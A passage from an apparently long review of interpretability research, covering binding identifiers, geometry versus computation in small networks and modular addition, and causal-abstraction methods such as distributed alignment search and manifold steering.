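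Feng and Steinhardt calculated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many prompts. They added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which swapped the countries' identifiers. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's identifiers instead had the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

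The identifiers also transferred between tasks. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original identifiers with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own identifiers, 71% with those from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with those from biographies, where chance was 33%. In one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism.

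*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that in longer lists, across nine models and ten tasks, a code based on position becomes unreliable for items in the middle of the context. Models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is paired with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. The lexical mechanism depends on the particular word, so binding is not wholly independent of content.

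Li and Webb trained models on a similar task with arbitrary tokens. An equivalent example in words is "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the identifier at the final token made both the transformer and the MLP give the other attribute every time. The transformer did so 44% of the time when every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five.

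### What would make a variable a symbol?

Yang and colleagues name two properties of symbol processing. The first is invariance, which means a variable has the same representation whatever its value. The second is indirection, which means the variable refers to content stored elsewhere. An invariant vector that affects the answer has only the first property.

One possible objection is that the ABA task requires very little. With only two rules, "the third item is an A" is equivalent to "the rule is ABA", and any network that solves the task in general must encode that one bit somewhere. If it encodes the bit along a consistent direction, it will have a high flip rate. The A might also just mark "first place", since every example starts with an A.

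Testing models on richer rules could show whether they represent variables or positions. In the patterns AABB and ABCB, the last item repeats the second distinct token, but that token first appears in third place in AABB and in second place in ABCB. If a model represents B as a variable, the representation should be the same in both patterns, whereas a position marker should differ.

Yang and colleagues would probably not see a position marker as a problem, because they themselves suggest that abstraction heads copy relative position. A computer's variables also refer to locations in memory, and Llama's retrieval heads seem to use A in this way. This answer works less well for Li and Webb's models, because Li and Webb found no retrieval heads and their flip rate tests invariance and causal effect but not indirection. Their results support calling the models "symbolic" only in a weaker sense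 than Yang and colleagues' definition.

The invariance is not perfect either. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues said the model probably implements an approximate version of the mechanism, because the heads' outputs contain some information about the tokens. They point out that people's reasoning also depends on content, so human symbols may be approximate too.

Griffiths, Lake, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the same comparison to question whether people reason with symbols. Philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", and that symbol systems explain this while the neural networks of the time did not. Griffiths and colleagues reply that modern networks now show much of the same flexibility, so the behaviour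 alone is no longer evidence of symbols. They think symbolic systems may describe the problem that people and networks solve, even if the process that solves it is not symbolic. They also accept that studies of how networks work internally could show that they implement symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's example requires combining symbols, which the ABA task hardly tests. Adding word vectors would give both sentences in the example the same representation. Feng and Steinhardt's additive identifiers avoid this only because each word has its own token position. If the model summed all the tagged vectors into one, swapping Alice's and Bob's identifiers would not change the total.

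A tensor product representation solves the problem by multiplying each word's vector $f_i$ by a vector for its role, $r_i$, before adding:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table of every entry of $f_i$ times every entry of $r_i$, and $W$ and $b$ turn the summed table into a vector. Let "cats" and "subject" both be $(1,0)$, and "dogs" and "object" both be $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" become

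$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted this formula to the representations of small networks and seven language models. When they replaced a network's own vectors with those the formula produced, the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the object's role, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

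This is stronger evidence of symbolic structure than a flip between two rules, because the same words and roles recombine. But it is evidence only about the representations, since the original network still computes the answer from them. That computation could be as general as a symbolic rule, or it could work only for the kinds of structure that appeared in training.

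## When does geometry mislead about computation?

Geometry is easier to compare with computation in networks trained on small, well-understood tasks, because researchers know what these networks have to compute. In these networks, a feature that is barely visible in the geometry can matter as much as one that dominates it. The same shape can be consistent with different algorithms, and some shapes have almost no effect on the answer.

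### Important features can be hard to see

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small MLP that learned to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about a string of ones and zeros. The easy question could be answered with a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and it computed each answer from its last hidden layer with a linear step. Yet the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the answer to the hard one only about 5%.

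Suppose a hidden state is $(3e, h)$, where the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The easy feature has a variance of 9 and the hard one a variance of 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. But output weights of $(1, 0)$ for one question and $(0, 3)$ for the other give scores of $3e$ and $3h$, which are equally strong because the larger weight makes up for the smaller signal.

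A principal component plot favours the easy feature because it shows the directions with the most variance. In the trained network, the top components clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed no clear trace of the hard one. RSA also favours the easy feature. The table gives the cosine similarity between hidden states in the small example and in two networks that each compute only one feature.

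| Pair of inputs | Both features | Easy only | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same easy, different hard | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| Different easy, same hard | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Both different | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Across all six pairs of the four possible inputs, the similarities in the first network correlate at 0.99 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.41 with those in the hard-only network. The similarities in the easy-only and hard-only networks correlate at −0.5. Judging by RSA, the first network would therefore seem to compute only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. In some comparisons, networks trained on identical hard tasks appeared less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks.

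The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the representation. Training the network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Network P has one hidden unit for "only the first is 1" and one for "only the second is 1", and outputs 1 if either unit is on. Network Q has one hidden unit for "at least one is 1" and one for "both are 1", and outputs 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off.

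| Inputs | Network P | Network Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | yes |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |

P gives the inputs 00 and 11 the same vector, while Q gives 01 and 10 the same vector. Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn either set of vectors into the other. The two networks always give the same answer, but the distances between vectors in P have a correlation of −0.79 with the corresponding distances in Q. A large network may mix several such encodings, which spreads the hard feature over many directions and leaves less variance in each. By contrast, a linear transformation can turn any natural encoding of a linear feature into any other.

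When Lampinen and colleagues accounted for both causes, they could explain most of the gap. But they had to know every possible encoding of the hard feature in advance, and nobody knows this for a language model.

Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order and showed Llama-3.1-8B many pairs of neighbours from it. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order when it predicted the next day. But the first two principal components of its hidden states still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. A plot of only the first two components would have missed the structure that matched the model's behaviour.

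Causal tests do not automatically correct this bias. Researchers usually choose their interventions by looking at components, clusters or probes, so a feature that these tools miss never gets tested. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others and make it look like the only cause. They propose characterising the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it.

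### Computing with encrypted vectors

Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case of the same separation. It allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified version of one scheme, which van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, uses a secret number, say 101. To encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, choose a whole number $q$ and a small whole number $r$ and compute

$$c = 101q + 2r + m.$$

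Anyone who knows the secret can recover $m$ by dividing $c$ by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd. For example, 712 and 1,215 both stand for 1, because they leave remainders of 5 and 3. Their sum is 1,927, which leaves 8, so it stands for 0. Their product is 865,080, which leaves 15, so it stands for 1. Adding the numbers computes the XOR of the two bits, and multiplying them computes whether both bits are 1. These two operations are enough to build any logical calculation, although practical schemes need a further step to keep the remainders from growing too large.

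The encrypted numbers have no obvious connection with the bits. For example, one of the two encryptions of 1 is even and the other is odd. Real schemes use numbers so large that finding the secret is impractical. A linear probe would not find the bits, even though the calculation is systematic.

The example of homomorphic encryption shows only that a systematic computation does not logically require a representation that looks systematic, so the absence of a parallelogram or a readable variable cannot by itself rule out relational reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that neural networks encrypt their hidden states. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may lead networks to use simpler formats.

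### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after 10 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network memorised these pairs quickly but learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

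The trained network's embeddings placed the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $t$ sits at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds two numbers by adding their angles, using

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

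On a clock with 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 1 is at $(0.87, 0.5)$ and 3 is at $(0, 1)$. The formulas give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 4, at 120 degrees. The score for 4 is 1, but 3 and 5 still score 0.87. The real network adds the scores from five circles with different frequencies. These scores all peak at the right answer but differ elsewhere, so the right answer stands out in the total.

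The circles suggested this algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues tested it with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3%.

A second algorithm can start from the same circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the Clock and propose an alternative, the Pizza, for a transformer whose attention weights are constant. The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 1 and 3, the average is $(0.43, 0.75)$, at 60 degrees, which is half of the 120 degrees needed. The network then doubles the angle. For 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on this clock, the average is at 240 degrees, and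 doubling gives 480, the same direction as 120.

The Clock procedure has to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do because it multiplies values by attention weights. The Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and an ordinary feed-forward layer can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the average of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. In general, the scores are

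$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The table shows the score of the right answer for four sums that all equal 4.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a test. They measured how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs the same distance apart, then divided that by how much it varies among all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if distance determines the score, as in the Pizza, and higher if it does not. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

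They also compared how the output changes when each input's embedding moves slightly. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one depends on the other, so the two effects can differ. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. Both networks' embeddings formed almost perfect circles, so the embeddings alone could not have distinguished the networks.

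Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that trained networks ever use the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention, including in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. These vectors should lie on a circle if a network adds angles, and fill a disc if it averages points. They filled discs in both released networks, and hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern with either kind of attention.

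*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that both networks follow one abstract algorithm despite low-level differences. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for instance, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any whole number below 12. In the Pizza network, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer much as a remainder would. Together, the groups pick out one number.

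This weakens the claim that the two networks are a real example of different algorithms with the same geometry. The circular embeddings still don't show which algorithm a network uses, since both accounts start from them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had to look at a later stage. They also rely largely on shapes, so two networks with the same disc might still process it differently. The large gap on Zhong and colleagues' distance test suggests that some difference remains.

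Nanda and colleagues' ablations also leave the question open. They are strong evidence about which frequencies the network uses but weaker evidence about how it combines the two numbers. Both algorithms depend on a few frequencies and produce scores that contain $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so a Pizza network would probably respond to the removal of frequencies in much the same way.

### A map the model hardly uses

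Some of the circles in these networks have little influence on the answer. In Nanda and colleagues' network, six frequencies stood out in the embeddings, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The constant-attention network had six circles, three of which were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the weaker circles formed early in training to help with opposite pairs, then lost most of their role as weight decay pruned the network.

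The grid of words that Park and colleagues found in Llama may be a larger example. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the model's predictions to copying and also explains why the grid appears. Induction circuits rely on previous-token heads, which add information about each word's predecessor to its hidden state. In a random walk on the grid, a word's predecessor is always one of its neighbours, so over many steps the word's average vector comes to include a mixture of them.

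A row of four words, A–B–C–D, shows the effect. If their vectors start out perpendicular with length 1, and we add to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, A becomes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, B becomes $(0.5, 1, 0.5, 0)$, C becomes $(0, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and D becomes $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. A's cosine similarity is now 0.87 with B, 0.29 with C and 0 with D. The vectors reflect the order of the row although nothing has used that order to make a prediction. The blog post did the same with 16 random vectors on a four-by-four grid, and one round of mixing made the grid visible.

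In Llama, removing the 32 strongest induction heads, which retrieve the word that followed the current one last time, lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact. An intact grid is therefore not enough for good performance. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid, while removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. The grid may still have an effect, since Park and colleagues report a preliminary test in which changing the states along the main components affected the predictions.

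The mixing account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, in which language models favour representations that change little between neighbours and move towards them as the context grows.

A model that had built a usable map should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open models, three from the Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B. They call a representation inert in a context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there.

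In one experiment, models had to name a valid next word after a random walk. They usually succeeded when the walk began their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The geometry was about equally good in both cases, and if anything slightly better in the second. This would be expected if the models rely on copying, because the simple copying rule works best when the last word of the walk comes immediately before the answer.

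In the other experiment, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. On four-by-four grids, their accuracy reached about 40% for rules of one or two steps. For one-step rules, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would give 33%. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed each word's grid coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could often work out the rule when given the map in words. The grid was also less distinct in the hidden states of words in the examples than in those of words in the walk.

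These results are good evidence that visible geometry does not guarantee a map the model can use. They are weaker evidence that the geometry plays no part in the computation, since the experiments did not intervene on it and a model might use the map but fail at a later step. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. These models are closed and their hidden states were not available, so their failures are not evidence about geometry. Newer models may do better.

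Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B uses the graph's structure as well as copying. They gave the model walks on a grid and on a ring, then took its internal state at the final word of one kind of prompt and inserted it into the other. In late layers, this transferred almost the whole preference for one graph's neighbours over the other's. The transferred preference even extended to neighbours that had never appeared together in the receiving prompt.

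That last result could still reflect copying, because the patched state came from a prompt in which those neighbours could have appeared together, and by a late layer it may already have contained the copied prediction. The steering result is harder to explain as copying. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states shifted the preference by 45% of the gap between the two graphs, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But steering was much less effective at promoting particular neighbours that the prompt had not shown. The evidence supports the claim that some direction influences which graph the model favours, but does not yet show that the model reads each neighbour off a map.

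### When geometry reflects the function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, determined exactly how far geometry can vary independently of function in networks with two linear layers. Such a network turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $h = W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2h$. If we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, each hidden vector $h$ becomes $Qh$, but the output stays the same because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels.

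Braun and colleagues used this sort of freedom to arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. They then adjusted a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ can change the function without changing the hidden vectors.

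Most of this freedom disappears if a network solves its task with the smallest possible hidden vectors and output weights. The training data then determine all the similarities between hidden vectors, so the vectors can only be rotated or reflected together. When a network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy with this solution, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar vectors.

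Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have this property. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and the product should be 1. If both weights are 1 and noise adds 0.1 to each, the product becomes 1.21. If the weights are 10 and 0.1, the same noise gives $10.1 \times 0.2 = 2.02$, so the balanced network is much less sensitive. Braun and colleagues prove that generalising well and tolerating noisy inputs do not guarantee this property, so a network can generalise well even if its geometry looks arbitrary.

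Training methods such as weight decay favour small weights, so trained networks may be more like the informative solutions than like the elephants. Braun and colleagues call this a bias of the training process and not a general principle. Weight decay also doesn't solve the problem of features that are hard to see, because Lampinen and colleagues found that their results generally persisted when they used it.

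Even so, geometry is a useful source of hypotheses. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy features researchers find this way do play a causal role, and that two networks often look alike because they share some computation. In modular addition, the circles led Nanda and colleagues to a formula that made precise predictions about the neurons and the outputs, and they could test each prediction.

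They also applied the formula to earlier stages of training. When they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, performance on new pairs began to improve well before the full network's did. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes through the data, the network was building the general solution while its test loss stayed flat. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. This evidence is more convincing than a plot of circles because frequencies taken from the finished network revealed a change earlier in training, before the network's answers improved.

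Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network, knew the exact function it had to compute, and could check all 12,769 possible inputs. People who study analogies lack these advantages. Even so, researchers disagree about how Nanda's network combines the two numbers. A language model that completes an analogy may depend on features that don't appear in any plot. The shapes that are visible need direct tests, such as manifold steering, which moves a hidden state along a curve to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

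## How can geometry be tested as a cause of behaviour?

A circle or a parallelogram in a model's hidden states may suggest how the model works, but researchers can't predict from the shape alone what will happen when they change those states. In causal abstraction, they make such predictions by writing down an algorithm that could solve the task and matching its variables to parts of the network. If the match is right, changing one of those parts should alter the network's answer in the same way that changing the corresponding variable alters the algorithm's.

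### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, applied this idea to a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, $w, x, y, z$, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs have the same relation:

$$(w = x) = (y = z).$$

(A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) is true because neither does. (A, B, C, C) is false because only one pair matches.

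An obvious algorithm computes $L$, whether the left pair matches, and $R$, whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. An alignment is a claim about which part of the network holds $L$ and which part holds $R$. Researchers test an alignment with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the result. For example, the base input could be (A, A, B, B) and the source input (A, B, C, D). In the algorithm, replacing the base's $L$ with the source's gives "no match" on the left and "match" on the right, so the answer becomes "false". The researcher then copies the activations of the part aligned with $L$ from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also answers "false".

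This pair is a demanding test because both inputs produce the answer "true" without patching. If the copied part held only the final answer, the patched network would still output "true". The copied part comes from a real input so that its meaning in the algorithm is known. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that researchers can interpret only interchange interventions on the network as interventions on the algorithm in this way.

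Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. It can also distinguish between algorithms that solve the task equally well. For example, the network might only copy the first object $w$ and do everything else in one later step. With (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, C, D, E) as the source, swapping $L$ should leave the answer "true", because the left pair matches in both inputs. Swapping $w$ would create (C, A, B, B), for which the answer is "false".

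### How distributed alignment search finds the part

A variable need not sit in its own group of neurons. Suppose $L$ and $R$ are $+1$ for a match and $-1$ for a mismatch, and a network with two neurons stores them as

$$h = (L + R,\; L - R), \qquad y = |h_1| - |h_2|,$$

answering "true" when $y$ is positive. This network solves the task. For (A, A, B, B) the state is $(2, 0)$, and for (A, B, C, D) it is $(-2, 0)$. Swapping $L$ should produce "false", but copying the first neuron gives $(-2, 0)$ and copying the second gives $(2, 0)$, and both still mean "true". A researcher who tried only single neurons would conclude that the network does not compute $L$.

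The fix is to swap along a direction instead. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{base}} + \big(d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, d.$$

With $d$ at 45 degrees to the first neuron's axis, this gives $(0, -2)$, so $y$ is $-2$ and the network outputs "false", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by gradient descent. It starts from a random rotation of the hidden state, swaps the chosen coordinates between many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers move towards the algorithm's. In the example, $y$ is 2 when $d$ is at 0 degrees, $-0.73$ at 30 degrees and $-2$ at 45 degrees, so training on this pair can rotate $d$ to 45 degrees, the correct direction. Training could equally end at 135 degrees, the direction for $R$, because swapping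 $R$ also makes this answer "false". Including pairs in which only the left relation differs rules out 135 degrees.

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task and found an alignment for both relations in its first layer with 100% interchange accuracy. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. For the algorithm that copies the first object, DAS stayed between 49% and 55%, where chance is 50%. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat optimistic. But DAS failed on the copying algorithm, so it probably would not find a good alignment for just any algorithm.

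A part that behaves like a relation may still be storing the related things. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by trying to split the part aligned with $L$ into smaller parts that held the individual objects, but accuracy stayed at chance. They then repeated the analysis on BERT, an older language model, which had to judge whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". They found a perfect alignment for the relation "taxi entails car", but the aligned part could be split into one part for each word with 97–98% accuracy. It stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment relation. The same check would be useful for the state at "Jane Austen" in Lee and colleagues' analogies, which may hold the relation "author of" or just the author.

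### Can a patch work through an unused pathway?

DAS searches for directions that produce the desired answer, and it may find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that simply outputs its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers and then combines them:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

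The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third seems to both vary with the input and affect the output.

We now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction halfway between the first two axes, $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The states are $(5, 0, 5)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the patched state is $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number. The patch turns variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in the second number, which does.

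Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and John then handed something over, and it has to name the recipient, Mary. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether John was named first or second, and that later heads use this signal to avoid repeating his name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to control the signal. The table shows how far each patch moved the model's preference from the right name towards the wrong one, where 100% means that the average preference is gone.

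| What the researchers patched | Whole state | Learned direction | Direction without its inert part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream, layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The inert part of the direction is the part that the block's output matrix maps to zero. Removing it should not change the direction's effect, and in the residual stream it changes the effect only a little. In the feed-forward block, removing it eliminates most of the effect, as expected if the direction relied on an inert part to activate a dormant one. Such directions are easy to find there because at least three quarters of the block's 3,072 dimensions are inert.

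Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. The three-number network itself gives one reason for doubt, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden state's component along $d$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, and the output weights multiply that by $\sqrt{2}$, so $d$ carries the whole of $x$ to the output and the rest of the state contributes zero. In coordinates rotated to include $d$, the component along $d$ produces the output, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to the other. Makelov and colleagues reply that the ambiguity is harder to maintain in a transformer, where the rotation would have to mix numbers from a feed-forward block with numbers from the residual stream. They also consider it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components would contain a real signal and another that cancels it.

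Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, clarify what the two sides disagree about. They prove that, for small enough changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, patching the learned direction moved the preference by 46.7%, while patching the whole state moved it by −8%. The rest must therefore contribute roughly −55%, whether one calls the direction a real signal or an illusion.

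They also show that DAS's usual training objective, cross-entropy, encourages such results because it keeps rewarding a direction for making the desired answer more likely, even after the patched model matches the source run. On one set of movie reviews, a learned direction in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead rewarded the direction for matching the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. The residual-stream direction in the table also has a larger effect than the whole state, though Makelov and colleagues have independent evidence that it is faithful. An excess therefore makes the size of a direction's effect poor evidence that the direction is faithful, but doesn't prove that it is illusory. Reporting the effect of the whole state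 at the same place is an easy way to check for an excess.

### Can a flexible alignment fit any algorithm?

DAS rotates the hidden state before the swap, which assumes that each variable lies in a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require flat subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the alignment can be any reversible function, it can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task.

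The proof also assumes that there are countably many inputs, as there are for text, and that no two of them have the same hidden state. Every possible answer must be reachable from some hidden state in each layer, and the algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in order. Roughly, the result holds because an alignment can act as a codebook when every input has its own hidden state. The codebook identifies the state, looks up what $L$ and $R$ would be for that input, swaps them, and picks a hidden state from which the network will give the required answer. Every interchange intervention then succeeds, even though the codebook, rather than the network, has run the algorithm.

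Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignments that worked well on new inputs, even though a codebook that covers every input might be impossible to learn from examples. On the equality task, they reached over 80% interchange accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. They then tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names in the two-name task, using language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The flexible alignments were perfect even before the models were trained, and two of the models never learned the task.

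One reply is to keep alignments linear, but then the conclusions depend on whether the network stores its variables linearly, and some networks don't. Another is to run the same search on an untrained network and use its score as a baseline, much as a control task does for a probe. Geiger and colleagues did this for their equality network. The search did no better than chance on a small random network, but began to beat chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest that the baseline would be informative. As the largest model learned the task with the names, simpler and simpler alignments were enough, and a linear one was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

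A third option is to limit the alignment to shapes that the hidden states form without intervention. A curve fitted to these natural states cannot be adjusted to produce a desired answer, so it has much less freedom than a codebook.

### Fitting a curve to states and another to answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) take the third option. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the layer 28 hidden states at the last token over all the questions with that answer, which gave seven averages for the days of the week. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve, called the activation manifold, through them. The curve is a closed loop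 for days and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert.$$

Suppose the model always gives the right day a probability of 80% and each neighbouring day 10%. Tuesday's probabilities are then at a distance of 0.66 from Wednesday's, 0.95 from Thursday's and 1 from Friday's. If the model always gave the right day 100%, every pair of days would be at distance 1 and there would be no loop. The shape of the behaviour manifold therefore depends on the small probabilities that the model gives to wrong answers.

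Next, the researchers measured the distance along each curve between pairs of points and correlated the two sets of distances. For comparison, they correlated the behaviour distances with straight-line distances between hidden states.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

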